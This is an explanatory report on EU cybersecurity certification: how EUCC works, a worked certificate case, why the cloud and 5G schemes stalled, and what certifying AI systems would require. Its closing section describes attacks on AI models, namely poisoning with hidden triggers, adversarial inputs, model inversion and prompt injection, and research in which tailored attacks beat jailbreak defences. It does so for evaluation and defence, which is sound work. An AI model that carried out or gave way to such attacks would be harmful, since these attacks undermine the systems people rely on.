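# EU cybersecurity certification schemes and the prospects for certifying AI systems

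## How an EU scheme is made and how a product is certified under EUCC

A cybersecurity certificate attests that a recognised body has evaluated a product or service against a fixed set of security requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Cybersecurity Act, created a common EU framework for certification schemes and gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a permanent mandate. Each scheme covers one class of product or service and sets the requirements, the evaluation methods, which bodies may issue certificates and how long a certificate lasts. EUCC, the first scheme to come into use, covers hardware and software products. Draft schemes for cloud services and 5G have stalled.

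The EU wanted common schemes because certification had developed country by country. In *One Year of EUCC*, the security-testing company atsec counts more than 238 evaluations over some 25 years under three national schemes, the German, the Swedish and the Italian. Under the SOG-IS agreement, some national authorities already recognised one another's certificates, and EUCC keeps much of that agreement's procedure. But every member state must recognise an EU certificate. National schemes for the same products lose their effect, and governments may not start new ones. ENISA's *What is EU Cybersecurity Certification?* makes the commercial case that vendors can advertise the security of their products and reach more customers.

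Certification is voluntary unless EU or national law requires it. The European Commission must assess at least every two years whether to make a scheme mandatory. Under other laws, a certificate can count as evidence that a product meets their requirements.

### From request to law

The Commission starts the process by publishing a rolling work programme of products and services that might benefit from a scheme. It must justify each entry on grounds such as diverging national schemes, market demand or a change in the threats. From that list it asks ENISA to prepare a candidate scheme, a draft with no legal force. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group (ECCG), in which the member states' certification authorities sit, may also request one in justified cases. ENISA must act on a request from the Commission, but its Management Board may refuse one from the ECCG if the Board gives reasons.

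ENISA then writes the draft. It sets up a working group for each candidate scheme, with experts from national administrations, EU bodies and the private sector. It must also consult the parties concerned in an open process, and explain how it did so when it submits the draft to the Commission. The ECCG advises ENISA during drafting and adopts an opinion on the draft. ENISA must take "utmost account" of this opinion, but it is not binding, and ENISA may submit the draft even if the ECCG gives no opinion.

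On paper, the national authorities cannot stop a draft at this stage. Only the Commission can turn a candidate scheme into law, through an implementing act (a regulation that fills in the detail of a law already passed), and it is not obliged to. Governments have their main influence at this last step, when a committee of member-state representatives votes on the text before the Commission adopts it. Under the voting rule that the European Parliament and Council chose for these schemes, the Commission may not adopt a text if the committee delivers no opinion, so a split committee can hold up a scheme much as one that opposes it can. Parliament and Council do not vote on individual schemes, though since February 2025 they can ask for quarterly information on a draft. No step from request to adoption has a deadline.

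### Assurance levels and the Common Criteria

A scheme may offer up to three assurance levels: basic, substantial and high. The level indicates how demanding the evaluation was and should match the risk of the product's intended use.

| Assurance level | Risks in view | Minimum evaluation | Who may issue the certificate | EUCC equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks | Review of technical documentation | A conformity assessment body; some schemes also allow the maker's own statement | Not offered |
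| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known vulnerabilities; tests that security functions work | Normally a conformity assessment body | AVA_VAN 1 or 2 |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by actors with significant skills and resources | The checks for substantial, plus penetration testing | The national certification authority, or a conformity assessment body with its approval or delegation | AVA_VAN 3, 4 or 5 |

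A conformity assessment body is an accredited laboratory or certifier. Under its legal definition, an assurance level reflects how closely a product was evaluated, but "as such does not measure the security" of the product. Two products at level high may protect quite different things, because evaluators check each one against its own list of claims.

The last column of the table comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), the act that created EUCC. The scheme is based on the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products. The standard lists security functions that a product can claim and checks that evaluators can perform. One family of checks, AVA_VAN, covers vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Its five grades set how hard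 the evaluators look and how capable an attacker they assume. Grades 1 and 2 assume what the standard calls a "basic" attack potential, grade 3 "enhanced-basic", grade 4 "moderate" and grade 5 "high".

EUCC has no basic level and forbids self-assessment. The top two grades, AVA_VAN 4 and 5, are hard to reach for most kinds of product because they require a specific evaluation method, and settled methods exist mainly for smart cards and tamper-resistant hardware such as payment terminals. A vendor of any other product needs a suitable listed protection profile (a reusable set of requirements for one product type) or a case-by-case exception from the national authority.

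### EUCC's start and its first certificates

According to the legal act, the Commission adopted EUCC on 31 January 2024 and published it on 7 February, and it entered into force twenty days later, on 27 February. Some published accounts, including ENISA's *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025), mistakenly give 27 February as the adoption date. The member states' committee had already approved the draft, which appeared in the EU's committee register on 19 December 2023, according to Europalov's *Cybersikkerhetsforordningen*, a Norwegian page tracking the act. Vendors could use the scheme from 27 February 2025, but the rules on qualifying laboratories and certifiers applied from the day it entered into force.

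France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issued the first two EUCC certificates, both at level high, and ENISA announced them on 2 April 2025. National schemes with the same scope then wound down. Evaluations that had begun under national rules by late February 2025 had another year to finish. Since the start of March 2026, as atsec notes, the national schemes may not issue new certificates. National certificates already issued stay valid until they expire.

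*EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, ENISA's public list, held 112 certificates in October 2026, some of them for protection profiles rather than products. The fifty most recent entries are mainly for chips, smart cards and electronic passports, with some for network equipment and smart-meter gateways. Ordinary application software is rare among them, and none of the fifty descriptions mentions AI. Three Chinese manufacturers appear, ZTE, H3C and Hikvision, and no EUCC rule depends on where a vendor is based.

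### From security target to expiry

A vendor begins by writing a security target, the document that states what the vendor claims the product protects, against what, and in which configuration. The vendor describes the security problem, meaning the threats and the assumptions about the setting in which customers will use the product. The vendor then derives objectives from the problem and selects matching requirements for each one from the Common Criteria catalogue. The vendor also proposes an assurance level and justifies it by the risk of the intended use, and the certification body checks whether the level is appropriate.

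Under EUCC, a vendor may write its security target from scratch, with considerable freedom over what to claim, or follow a protection profile, which narrows that freedom. Profiles exist for passports, tachographs, payment terminals and other products whose buyers want every supplier assessed against the same requirements. Because a profile sets the benchmark for a whole product category, it must itself be certified, either by a public body or by a private certifier that has the national authority's approval for that particular profile.

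Two kinds of conformity assessment body carry out the next steps. A laboratory examines the product and the vendor's evidence, which can include source code, and writes a technical report. A certification body reviews the report, checks that the laboratory applied the criteria correctly, and issues the certificate if neither body has an objection. National accreditation bodies confirm that both are competent. For level high, the national certification authority must also authorise them, after interviews and a review of at least one pilot case.

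In return, the vendor signs commitments to advertise the certificate only within its stated scope and to sell under it only units "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated. ENISA publishes the certificate and a certification report. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) now requires it to publish the security target too, which is sensible because a reader cannot tell what a certificate covers without it.

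The holder has duties for as long as the certificate lasts. When it learns of a possible vulnerability, it must record it and analyse whether an attacker could exploit it, taking the certificate's AVA_VAN grade into account. If only an attacker stronger than the grade covers could exploit the flaw, it counts as "residual", and the holder monitors it and keeps the certificate. If the flaw is exploitable at the certified grade, the holder reports it to the certification body and proposes a remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no remedy exists, the certification body withdraws the certificate. National authorities also check a sample of at least 4% of certificates each year, which is currently a handful.

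Products, especially software, also change after certification. In December 2025 the European Commission defined a minor change as one that does not weaken the assurance behind the certificate, and a major change as one that may. For a minor change, the certification body adds a maintenance report and issues no new certificate, under the consolidated rules on EUR-Lex (2025). A major change requires the laboratory to re-evaluate the product, though it can reuse earlier results that still apply. The Commission's examples of major changes include fixing an exploitable vulnerability. Because re-evaluation could delay an urgent fix, EUCC allows the vendor to have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product. The vendor may then ship a patch for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory re-evaluates the product, provided that it submits the patch within five working days.

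New attacks can make a certified product less secure even if the product has not changed. EUCC therefore provides for re-assessment, in which the original laboratory repeats the parts of its work affected by new threats, especially the vulnerability analysis. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. Without an extension, a certificate expires within five years unless the national authority has approved a longer term.

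### A worked case: Blancco File Eraser

Blancco File Eraser is a Windows program that destroys selected files. Ordinary deletion removes only the reference to a file and leaves the data on the disk, where recovery tools can find it. Blancco's program overwrites the contents before deleting the file, then writes a report of what it did. It received its certificate on 26 June 2026.

*Blancco File Eraser v8.7.1 Security Target v7* (Zunjurke, 2026) defines a single threat, which is that someone gains access to a storage device after the erasure and recovers the files with software or hardware tools. The matching objective is that any attempt to read the original data will fail, and the matching catalogue requirement is FDP_RIP.1, which covers residual information. Similarly, a policy that the program must report its results leads to a requirement for audit records. The security target assumes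 trained users who follow the manual, hardware and an operating system that work correctly, a correct clock, and somewhere to store the reports. It follows no protection profile.

The assumption about hardware and operating system matters more than its brief wording suggests. The program overwrites data through Windows and does not distinguish between hard disks and solid-state drives, so its central claim holds only if the overwrite reaches the old data.

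The first draft of the security target dates from April 2025, and several rounds of comments from atsec followed. In March 2026 the product moved to a new version because of issues the laboratory had reported, so the evaluation seems to have changed the software as well as the paperwork. The process took about fourteen months from first draft to certificate, for a small program with one threat. *Certification Report* (Hedberg, 2026) records that the evaluators repeated a sample of the developer's tests and added their own. The laboratory and the certification body both belong to one Swedish company, atsec information security AB. The EUCC rules call for the two functions to operate independently but allow a single body to perform both.

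atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate* gives the result as level substantial, "EAL2 with AVA_VAN.2, augmented by ALC_FLR.2". The labels mean the following:

- Substantial is the EU assurance level. It follows from the AVA_VAN grade alone.
- EAL2 is the second of seven ready-made packages of checks in the Common Criteria, called evaluation assurance levels. sec-certs' *Blancco File Eraser v. 8.7.1*, an automatically extracted record, lists the components. They cover the design documents, the user guidance, delivery, testing and the security target itself.
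- AVA_VAN.2 is the second grade of vulnerability analysis. EAL2 already includes it, and the label repeats it because the EU level depends on it.
- ALC_FLR.2 concerns flaw remediation: the developer must have a procedure for receiving reports of security flaws and acting on them. No EAL package contains this check, hence "augmented".
- EUCC-3089-2026-001, the certificate's identifier, combines the scheme, the certification body's number, the year and a serial number.

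The EAL number alone is a poor guide to the EU level. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) lists an NXP chip platform with a package based on EAL4, only two steps above Blancco's, but its vulnerability analysis is at AVA_VAN.5, which puts it at the top of level high.

### What the certificate attests

Hedberg opens the Blancco report with a disclaimer that the certificate relates to the product's cybersecurity requirements "at the moment of issuance", is not an endorsement, and carries no warranty that the product is free of defects or fit for its purpose. Some of this is legal caution, but the technical scope is also narrow. The certificate covers version 8.7.1, six overwriting methods and a named set of Windows versions. The testers used only the Data Center edition, but the two other editions share the certificate because their erasing and reporting functions are the same. The evaluation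 did not cover Blancco's management console, which many corporate customers would presumably use with the program.

Within those limits, the certificate shows that an accredited laboratory checked the vendor's claims at a stated depth and found that they held. It does not show that the vendor made the right claims, or that a customer's computers satisfy the four assumptions.

ENISA's *Blancco File Eraser* (2026), the official entry, gives the certificate's expiry date as 25 June 2031. The program will almost certainly change before then. Because the certificate includes no evaluated patching procedure, a version that fixes an exploitable vulnerability in 8.7.1 would need re-evaluation before Blancco could sell it as certified. Until then, customers who installed the fix would be running a safer but uncertified program. Version 8.7.1 would stay certified, despite the vulnerability, until the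 certification body suspended or withdrew the certificate.

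## Why the cloud and 5G schemes stalled, and the 2026 proposal to restart them

EUCC turned a certification practice that several national authorities already shared into EU law. Cloud services had no shared practice to build on, and governments disagreed about what a cloud certificate should show. France wanted the top level to show that foreign governments could not access a customer's data. The Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland were among the governments that opposed including ownership and location requirements. This disagreement has stalled the cloud scheme, EUCS, since 2022.

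### EUCS from request to stalemate

The Commission asked ENISA for a cloud scheme in November 2019, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2026), which reviews ENISA and the certification framework. In 2017 the Commission had estimated the cost of security compliance for cloud services at €1.2 billion, and it hoped that common certification would save the EU public sector €1.1 billion a year.

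ENISA published its first draft in December 2020. The draft covered every kind of cloud service, from rented servers to finished applications, and offered all three assurance levels. Its only sovereignty requirement was that a provider tell customers where it stored and processed their data.

Drafts that circulated from 2022 added sovereignty requirements, which are conditions on where data is held, who owns the provider and which country's laws can reach it. By 2023 these formed a stricter grade on top of level high, usually called High+. ENISA intended it for especially sensitive data, where a breach could threaten public order, public safety, human life or health, or intellectual property. Under the draft of May 2023, a provider seeking High+ had to show that:

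- its registered head office and global headquarters were in an EU member state;
- no company with its headquarters outside the EU had effective control over it, whether directly or indirectly, alone or with others, and including the power to block decisions;
- it stored and processed all customer data in the EU, and operated and maintained the service from there;
- the employees who could access that data had passed a screening and worked in the EU;
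- EU law took precedence over any other law that applied to the service.

A European subsidiary of Amazon, Microsoft or Google would have failed the control test no matter how well it protected its servers. To qualify, an American company would have had to hold only a minority stake in a joint venture under European control.

ENISA's draft of March 2024 dropped High+ and went back to requiring a provider to disclose where it kept data and which countries' laws applied to it. This did not break the deadlock, partly because EU schemes displace national ones. France already certifies cloud services under SecNumCloud, a national scheme that limits non-EU shareholders to 24% individually and 39% together. If the Commission adopted EUCS without sovereignty requirements, France could lose SecNumCloud and the requirements in it. The member states' certification group put off its opinion on the new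 draft in spring 2024, and the Commission has still not adopted the scheme. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) wrote that member states had tried to define a sovereign cloud through EUCS and had failed to agree.

### Is foreign law a security risk?

France, with support from Italy and Spain, argued that a certificate at the highest level means little if a foreign court can order the provider to hand over the data. The usual example is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if the servers are in Europe. In April 2024 eighteen European companies, including Airbus, Deutsche Telekom, Orange and OVHcloud, asked governments to restore the ownership and headquarters conditions. That summer the French data protection authority, the CNIL, objected that the revised draft no longer let a provider show that data was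 protected from foreign authorities.

The risk is real, though it is hard to say how large. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, but added that this had not happened. Encryption helps if only the customer holds the keys, but mostly for stored data, because a provider normally has to decrypt data before running software on it.

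Opponents replied that a provider's nationality is no guide to the quality of its security. The technology association CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, opposed the conditions as discriminatory. In June 2024, a group of 26 industry associations from across Europe asked for a scheme without them, saying their members needed access to the full range of cloud services. Several governments also feared that the conditions would cut their public bodies off from the largest providers. EUCS would be voluntary, but the NIS2 Directive, the EU's law on the security of essential services, lets member states require the organisations it covers to use certified services. Providers could therefore have needed the High+ label to sell in parts of the market.

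Both sides have a point, because they are describing different attackers. Schemes in the Common Criteria tradition grade attackers by skill and resources. A government that can obtain data with a court order needs neither, and penetration tests cannot detect that threat. But addressing it requires judging foreign states and their laws, which testing laboratories have no special competence to do.

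### Could the 2019 Act have carried such conditions?

Supporters could point to one of the objectives that the Cybersecurity Act sets for every scheme, which is to protect data against unauthorised access and disclosure throughout the life of a product or service. This objective arguably covers disclosure to a foreign court, because the customer has not authorised it. The Act also lets a scheme define its own cybersecurity requirements where no suitable standard exists.

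The Act's rules for schemes contain no test of ownership or headquarters. The Commission would have had to introduce one through an implementing act, which may only fill in detail. In a 2012 case about sea border patrols, the EU Court of Justice held that the legislature must make the essential political choices itself. Excluding the largest cloud providers from a certification level because of their ownership looks very much like such a choice.

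No court has ruled on the point. Conditions on data location, staff screening and remote maintenance would probably have survived a legal challenge, since they concern how a provider runs the service. The ownership condition was much harder to defend, and a rejected provider would have had a strong reason to sue.

### The 5G scheme

The Commission asked for a 5G scheme in February 2021. ENISA was to build on arrangements that the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, already ran:

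- NESAS covers network equipment. Auditors examine how a manufacturer develops and maintains its products, and laboratories test the products against specifications from 3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards.
- SAS covers the sites where companies produce SIM cards or manage subscriptions remotely.
- A third arrangement covers eSIMs, the chips soldered into a phone in place of a removable card. Laboratories evaluate these under the Common Criteria.

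The eSIM part was the easiest because EUCC uses the same standard. ENISA prepared specifications for certifying eSIMs under EUCC and did not need separate evaluation rules. The other two parts fit the EU framework less well. NESAS, for example, developed as a way for operators to compare suppliers. It produces audit and test reports, whereas an EU scheme needs accredited bodies, an assurance level, and a certificate that can be suspended or withdrawn.

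The European Commission says both the 5G and cloud drafts were hard to turn into legal acts, and blames wide-ranging requests and a lack of established standards in some areas. Politics probably mattered less for the 5G scheme than for EUCS, because governments had already taken up the question of Chinese suppliers separately in the 5G Toolbox, a set of non-binding recommendations from 2020 that includes restrictions on high-risk suppliers. A 5G certificate would have shown whether a base station met its specifications without settling whether an operator should buy from Huawei.

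ENISA has meanwhile been working on candidate schemes for the EU's digital identity wallets and for managed security services, such as outsourced incident response.

### What the Commission's evaluation found

The evaluation, published in January 2026, covers 2019 to 2023. It concludes that the certification framework "partially achieved its objectives". National authorities cooperate more than before, and 92% of the stakeholders surveyed thought that member states could not have made certification cheaper and simpler on their own. But no scheme was in force during the period, so the benefits remained "potential".

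EUCC took 55 months "from initiation to adoption". The document that gives this figure also gives 4.5 years, or 54 months, from the Commission's request, and elsewhere "nearly five years". A figure of 57 months also circulates. Different starting dates would explain most of these differences. EUCC was adopted in January 2024, 55 months after the Cybersecurity Act entered into force in June 2019 and 57 months after Parliament and Council signed it that April. The 55-month figure is better for judging the procedure, since nobody could use the framework before the Act was in force.

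For EUCC, the Commission's interviewees blamed inexperience, the difficulty of rewriting an agreement between governments as EU law, and staff shortages at the Commission. The proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also drew attention away in 2022. For EUCS, they mainly blamed the sovereignty dispute, which divided the member states and shifted discussion in their certification group from technical to political matters. Critics also complained that the drafting lacked transparency.

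National capacity was uneven. One member state had seven times as many full-time staff as another for similar work on issuing certificates. ENISA struggled to keep specialists, and from 2017 to 2023 it filled between 74% and 90% of its posts.

The evidence for this account is fairly limited. The contractors invited 856 people to take part in the survey and received 209 responses, 70 of them from people involved in certification. They held 13 interviews on the certification framework, with 31 people, and only three of the nine members they approached in the official stakeholder group responded. The people who had worked on the schemes broadly agreed on why they were late, so the evidence is enough to establish the reasons. It is not enough to show whether certification makes products safer or cheaper to sell, and the Commission accepts that it was too early to tell.

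### What Cybersecurity Act 2 would change

In 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the 2019 Cybersecurity Act, though certification would stay voluntary. *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (European Commission, 2026) lists the "stalled implementation" of the certification framework among the four problems the new law is meant to solve.

Under the 2026 proposal, ENISA would have 12 months by default to draft a scheme. A deadline like this is overdue, but it would not have kept the cloud scheme, EUCS, from stalling, because it covers only drafting. ENISA published its first EUCS draft 13 months after the request, and the delays came after that. Similarly, ENISA finished its EUCC draft in May 2021, and the legal text and the committee of member states took another 32 months.

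The more important change for EUCS would limit schemes to technical criteria. This would settle the legal question against High+, and a future cloud certificate would cover technical security but not the provider's ownership. Non-technical risk, chiefly a foreign state's influence over a supplier, would move to a separate regime for supply chains. Under that regime, the Commission or at least three member states could request an EU-wide risk assessment to identify a sector's key assets and the threats to them. Mobile operators would then have to remove high-risk suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. Article 110 of the proposal gives them at most 36 months from the publication of the list of such suppliers, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

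The separation is not complete, however, because the proposal would bar high-risk suppliers from obtaining certificates. It defines them as companies established in, or controlled from, a country that poses cybersecurity concerns. If the EU classified Chinese holders of EUCC certificates, such as ZTE and Hikvision, as high-risk, they could not obtain certification, whatever the laboratory found. American cloud providers, the main losers under High+, would be unaffected unless the EU took the remarkable step of treating the United States as a country of concern.

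The proposal would also let ENISA draft a scheme for certifying an organisation's "cyber posture", meaning its overall security rather than that of one product. The Commission is thinking first of organisations covered by the NIS2 Directive, many of which must prove much the same things to several regulators. A single certificate could replace some of that work. Demand is uncertain, though, because companies told the evaluators that they often relied on international ISO/IEC standards rather than ENISA's schemes.

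### Objections, and where the proposal stands

Most of the public opposition has come from mobile operators and concerns the supply-chain rules. The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that replacing equipment could use up the money for 5G and 6G networks, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026) reports similar complaints. The Chinese state owns both outlets, which gave them an interest in printing these complaints, but the operators' worry about cost is plausible. In the Xinhua report, the Austrian operator Drei estimates its own cost at several hundred million euros. Its competitor Magenta Telekom cites an estimate of up to €40 billion for Europe from the GSMA, the industry's own association.

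Magenta also rejects the exclusion of manufacturers "solely on the basis of their origin" and asks for "objective certification" instead. Its parent company, Deutsche Telekom, signed the 2024 letter in favour of ownership conditions for cloud providers. The two positions are easier to reconcile commercially than in principle, because Deutsche Telekom competes with American companies in selling cloud services, and Magenta, its Austrian subsidiary, buys network equipment from Chinese companies.

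The European Commission's January proposal made some allowance for cost by calling for an assessment of the economic effects, including the available alternatives, before the measures are defined. EU governments have gone further to accommodate operators. According to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, a text from the governments seen by Reuters would make the 36-month deadline for removing these suppliers more flexible, depending on the security risk, the state of the network and the alternatives.

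In late November 2026 Politico reported a larger retreat by the member states, which had abandoned the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, for fear of Chinese retaliation. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, writes that regulators would now concentrate on individual companies and could still ban or remove their equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the change, arguing that the EU would lose influence by refusing to name its adversaries. The change also affects certification, because the Commission's definition of a high-risk supplier starts from the country. Without a list of countries, someone would have to make the case against each company before it lost access to certificates.

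In early December 2026, the proposal was not yet law. The governments' changes are a negotiating position, and Parliament must also agree to the final text. Until then, the 2019 Act applies, including its procedure for EUCS.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The sovereignty requirements now appear in a different proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission published on 3 June 2026. The Act aims to expand Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign providers. One part would sort the cloud services that public bodies buy into four "Union assurance levels". These are separate from the basic, substantial and high assurance levels used in cybersecurity certification, and they grade a service's independence from foreign control as well as its security.

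For levels 2 to 4, a provider would need an independent audit, which would check, among other things, that it holds an EU cybersecurity certificate of at least level substantial, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud* (2026). For level 4, the provider would need a certificate at level high under an EU cloud scheme and would have to be free from control by a non-EU country, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026). Level 4 therefore comes close to the old High+, but the ownership test would be in a law passed by Parliament and Council, which would remove the main legal objection to it.

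The political objection remains. CCIA attacked the proposal on the day it appeared, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). Connect Europe (2026), the association of European telecoms operators, welcomes common sovereignty criteria but wants them to be proportionate. Irion (2026), writing with Zuzanna Warso in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, criticises the proposal from the opposite direction, arguing that the Commission has treated dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem and that the rules will probably preserve the status quo. The proposal was still going through the legislature on 18 November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service published *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

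EUCS has therefore become more necessary but is no closer to adoption. No provider can hold a level-high certificate under an EU cloud scheme until such a scheme exists, so no provider could reach the top level of the new framework when it took effect. Before the proposal came out, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, asked the Commission to describe the "implementation uncertainties for EUCS" in more detail.

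## What certifying an AI system would take, and whether it needs its own scheme

EUCC does not exclude products that contain AI. If a vendor submitted a camera with a built-in image classifier, a laboratory would know how to examine the camera's passwords, network ports and update mechanism. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for ENISA, argues that AI is essentially software, so general security standards can reduce many of its risks, given guidance on how to apply them. The trained model is harder to certify because its behaviour comes from data, not from code an evaluator can read.

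### Attacks on a trained model

Four kinds of attack target the model itself:

- Data poisoning: an attacker alters the training data or the model to change its behaviour, for example by planting a hidden trigger.
- Adversarial inputs: an attacker makes small changes to an input that cause a large change in the output, such as a wrong label on an image.
- Model inversion: an attacker queries the model and uses its answers to reconstruct information about its training data.
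- Prompt injection: an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as an email, so that the model follows them.

Bezombes and colleagues describe the first three but not prompt injection. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later named it alongside poisoning and adversarial attacks, so any fixed list of required tests would probably need frequent revision.

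A laboratory can try to install an unsigned update on a camera and record whether the camera rejects it. Testing a classifier against adversarial inputs doesn't give such a simple pass or fail, because the classifier makes some mistakes even when nobody is attacking it and there are too many possible images to test them all. The laboratory therefore tries a sample of attacks and measures the share that succeed. That share depends on which attacks it chose, how many attempts it allowed, how much the attacker knew about the model and what counted as a success.

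Penetration tests of ordinary software are incomplete too, but when testers find a missing password check, the vendor can add it and the testers can confirm that it works. A classifier trained to resist one doctored image may still fail on another.

If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks succeeds, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. But that figure applies only to attacks like those in the sample, and a real attacker does not choose at random. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero.

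Mathematical proof can sometimes replace sampling. For some models, an evaluator can prove that no change below a given size will alter the label the model gives a particular image. The proof does not cover other images or other kinds of change. In 2023, Bezombes and colleagues still considered robustness certification an active area of research.

Poisoning is hard to find by testing because a model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until the trigger appears, so an evaluator would also have to check where the training data came from and who could change it. Bezombes and colleagues found that developers' ability to trace data and model components was still "largely unaddressed in practice".

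### ENISA's feasibility study

ENISA followed the 2023 report with a study of whether cybersecurity certification could work for AI. The agency discussed preliminary observations at a conference in Athens that May, according to its *Exploring the Feasibility of EU Cybersecurity Certification in support of New Technologies* (2023).

The slides for ENISA's *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (2024) describe an analysis of use cases, including a clinic that uses a rented cloud platform to train a tool for reading X-rays. For each case, the analysts asked which laws applied, what security requirements followed and which certification schemes might cover those requirements.

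To assess the risks, they adapted ENISA's existing method for sectoral cybersecurity assessments. They first listed the assets to protect, following ISO/IEC 27005, the international standard on information security risk. Next they wrote risk scenarios. They took AI threats, such as dataset poisoning and model inversion, from ISO/IEC 27090, then a draft guide to security threats against AI systems, and ordinary IT threats from ISO/IEC 27005. Finally they rated the consequences, likelihood and attack potential on the scales of ENISA's method. EUCC's grades of vulnerability analysis also differ by attack potential, so a risk rating could in principle indicate the AVA_VAN grade a product needs.

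A thematic group supported the work. Its members came from ENISA's working groups on EUCC, EUCS and 5G, and from the Commission, member states and the European standards bodies. They knew what the existing schemes could accommodate, but they may also have been inclined to reuse them.

The study found several difficulties. Developers retrain models, which changes the product after its evaluation. In an AI supply chain, one company may supply the model, another the data and a third the computers, so a certificate has to specify whose work it covers. The line between security and other aspects of trustworthiness is also unclear. Data quality and explainability are not security properties in the usual sense, but weak data checks make poisoning easier, and an opaque model makes an attack harder to investigate.

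ENISA gave a preliminary answer in January 2025. Pascu (2025), in *AI and Cybersecurity*, listed what certification would need before it could cover AI:

- EUCC would need AI-specific security requirements beyond those in the Common Criteria catalogue, and protection profiles for AI products.
- EUCS would need extension profiles containing AI-specific controls.
- Vendors would need a way to combine certificates, so that an AI application could, for example, rely on the certificate of the cloud service beneath it.
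- Laboratories would need evaluation standards written for machine learning.
- Organisations would need standards on AI threats, and guidance on assessing the risks of particular uses.

Pascu called the results encouraging, but described the work as a feasibility study, "not a full-fledged AI cybersecurity scheme". She announced a report and an open consultation for the first quarter of 2025, but there is no public trace of either. In ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025), published that December, Philippe Blot, deputy head of the certification unit, says feasibility studies now help to prepare requests for schemes, but he does not mention the one on AI. The slides give ENISA's conclusions without the analysis behind them, so outsiders cannot check how well the existing schemes fitted each use case.

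Whether AI systems need their own scheme also depends partly on EUCS, which does not yet exist. Vendors could use AI extensions to EUCC as soon as the Commission adopted them, but they could not use extensions to EUCS until that scheme was also adopted.

### An invented example: a camera at a depot gate

This example uses a hypothetical camera and invented test results. The camera monitors a depot gate at night. Its classifier labels each scene "person", "vehicle" or "empty", and "person" triggers an alarm. The maker trains the model at its own offices and sends customers a retrained version twice a year. The maker applies for an EUCC certificate at the "substantial" assurance level, with vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN.2.

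The security target must list the threats. Someone on the network might replace the camera's software or its model. An intruder might wear a printed pattern that makes the classifier miss them. Someone with access to the classifier's output might reconstruct pictures of people in the training data, and someone else might add manipulated pictures to that data. Prompt injection is not a threat here because the classifier does not take instructions.

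The certification body should object if the maker simply assumes that its training data is clean, because the assumptions in a security target are supposed to describe the customer's setting, not the maker's own work. Even so, the evaluation might not look closely at the data. Checks on the security of the developer's premises start at EAL3, so the EAL2 package, which Blancco used for its file eraser, does not include them.

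The maker can select access-control requirements for network attacks from the Common Criteria catalogue, but it has to write its own requirement for the printed pattern. This might read: "An intruder using a printed pattern avoids detection in at most 5% of approaches." The security target would also have to specify the conditions, such as a walking adult, a distance of 2 to 15 metres and working gate lights. Without these conditions, the 5% would mean very little, since almost any camera fails in the dark.

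The laboratory would start with conventional tests. It would try to install an unsigned model, search for publicly known vulnerabilities and attack the network interface. Then it would turn to the classifier:

- It would measure how often the camera misses people who wear ordinary clothes, to have a baseline.
- It would design patterns on a computer, print them and send people through the gate wearing them.
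- It would look for images that slow the classifier down enough to delay the alarm.
- It would query the classifier and try to reconstruct training pictures.
- It would inspect the maker's records of where the data came from, and test for known kinds of hidden trigger.

Suppose the laboratory tries 20 patterns 30 times each, and the camera misses 18 of the 600 approaches. The measured rate is 3%, and the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true average is below about 4.4%, so the camera passes. With 24 misses, the measured rate would be 4%, still under the limit, but the upper bound would rise to about 5.6%, and the laboratory could not confirm the claim without more trials.

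The average can also hide a pattern that works far more often than the rest. If 12 of the 18 misses came from a single pattern, that pattern worked in 12 of its 30 trials, or 40% of the time, and an intruder who knew this would wear only that pattern. The limit should therefore apply to the worst pattern found, which takes more testing. To show with 95% confidence that one pattern succeeds less than 5% of the time, the laboratory needs at least 59 approaches without a miss.

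Deciding how good the patterns must be is a separate problem. Evaluators judge attack potential by factors such as the time, opportunity and specialist tools an attack requires, according to the European Commission's *Union Rolling Work Programme for European cybersecurity certification* (2024). Designing a pattern against one particular model takes expertise, so evaluators might reasonably place it above the basic potential that AVA_VAN.2 assumes and treat the weakness as residual. But once somebody posts the pattern online, anyone with a printer can use it, so a weakness that was residual at certification could become exploitable a week later.

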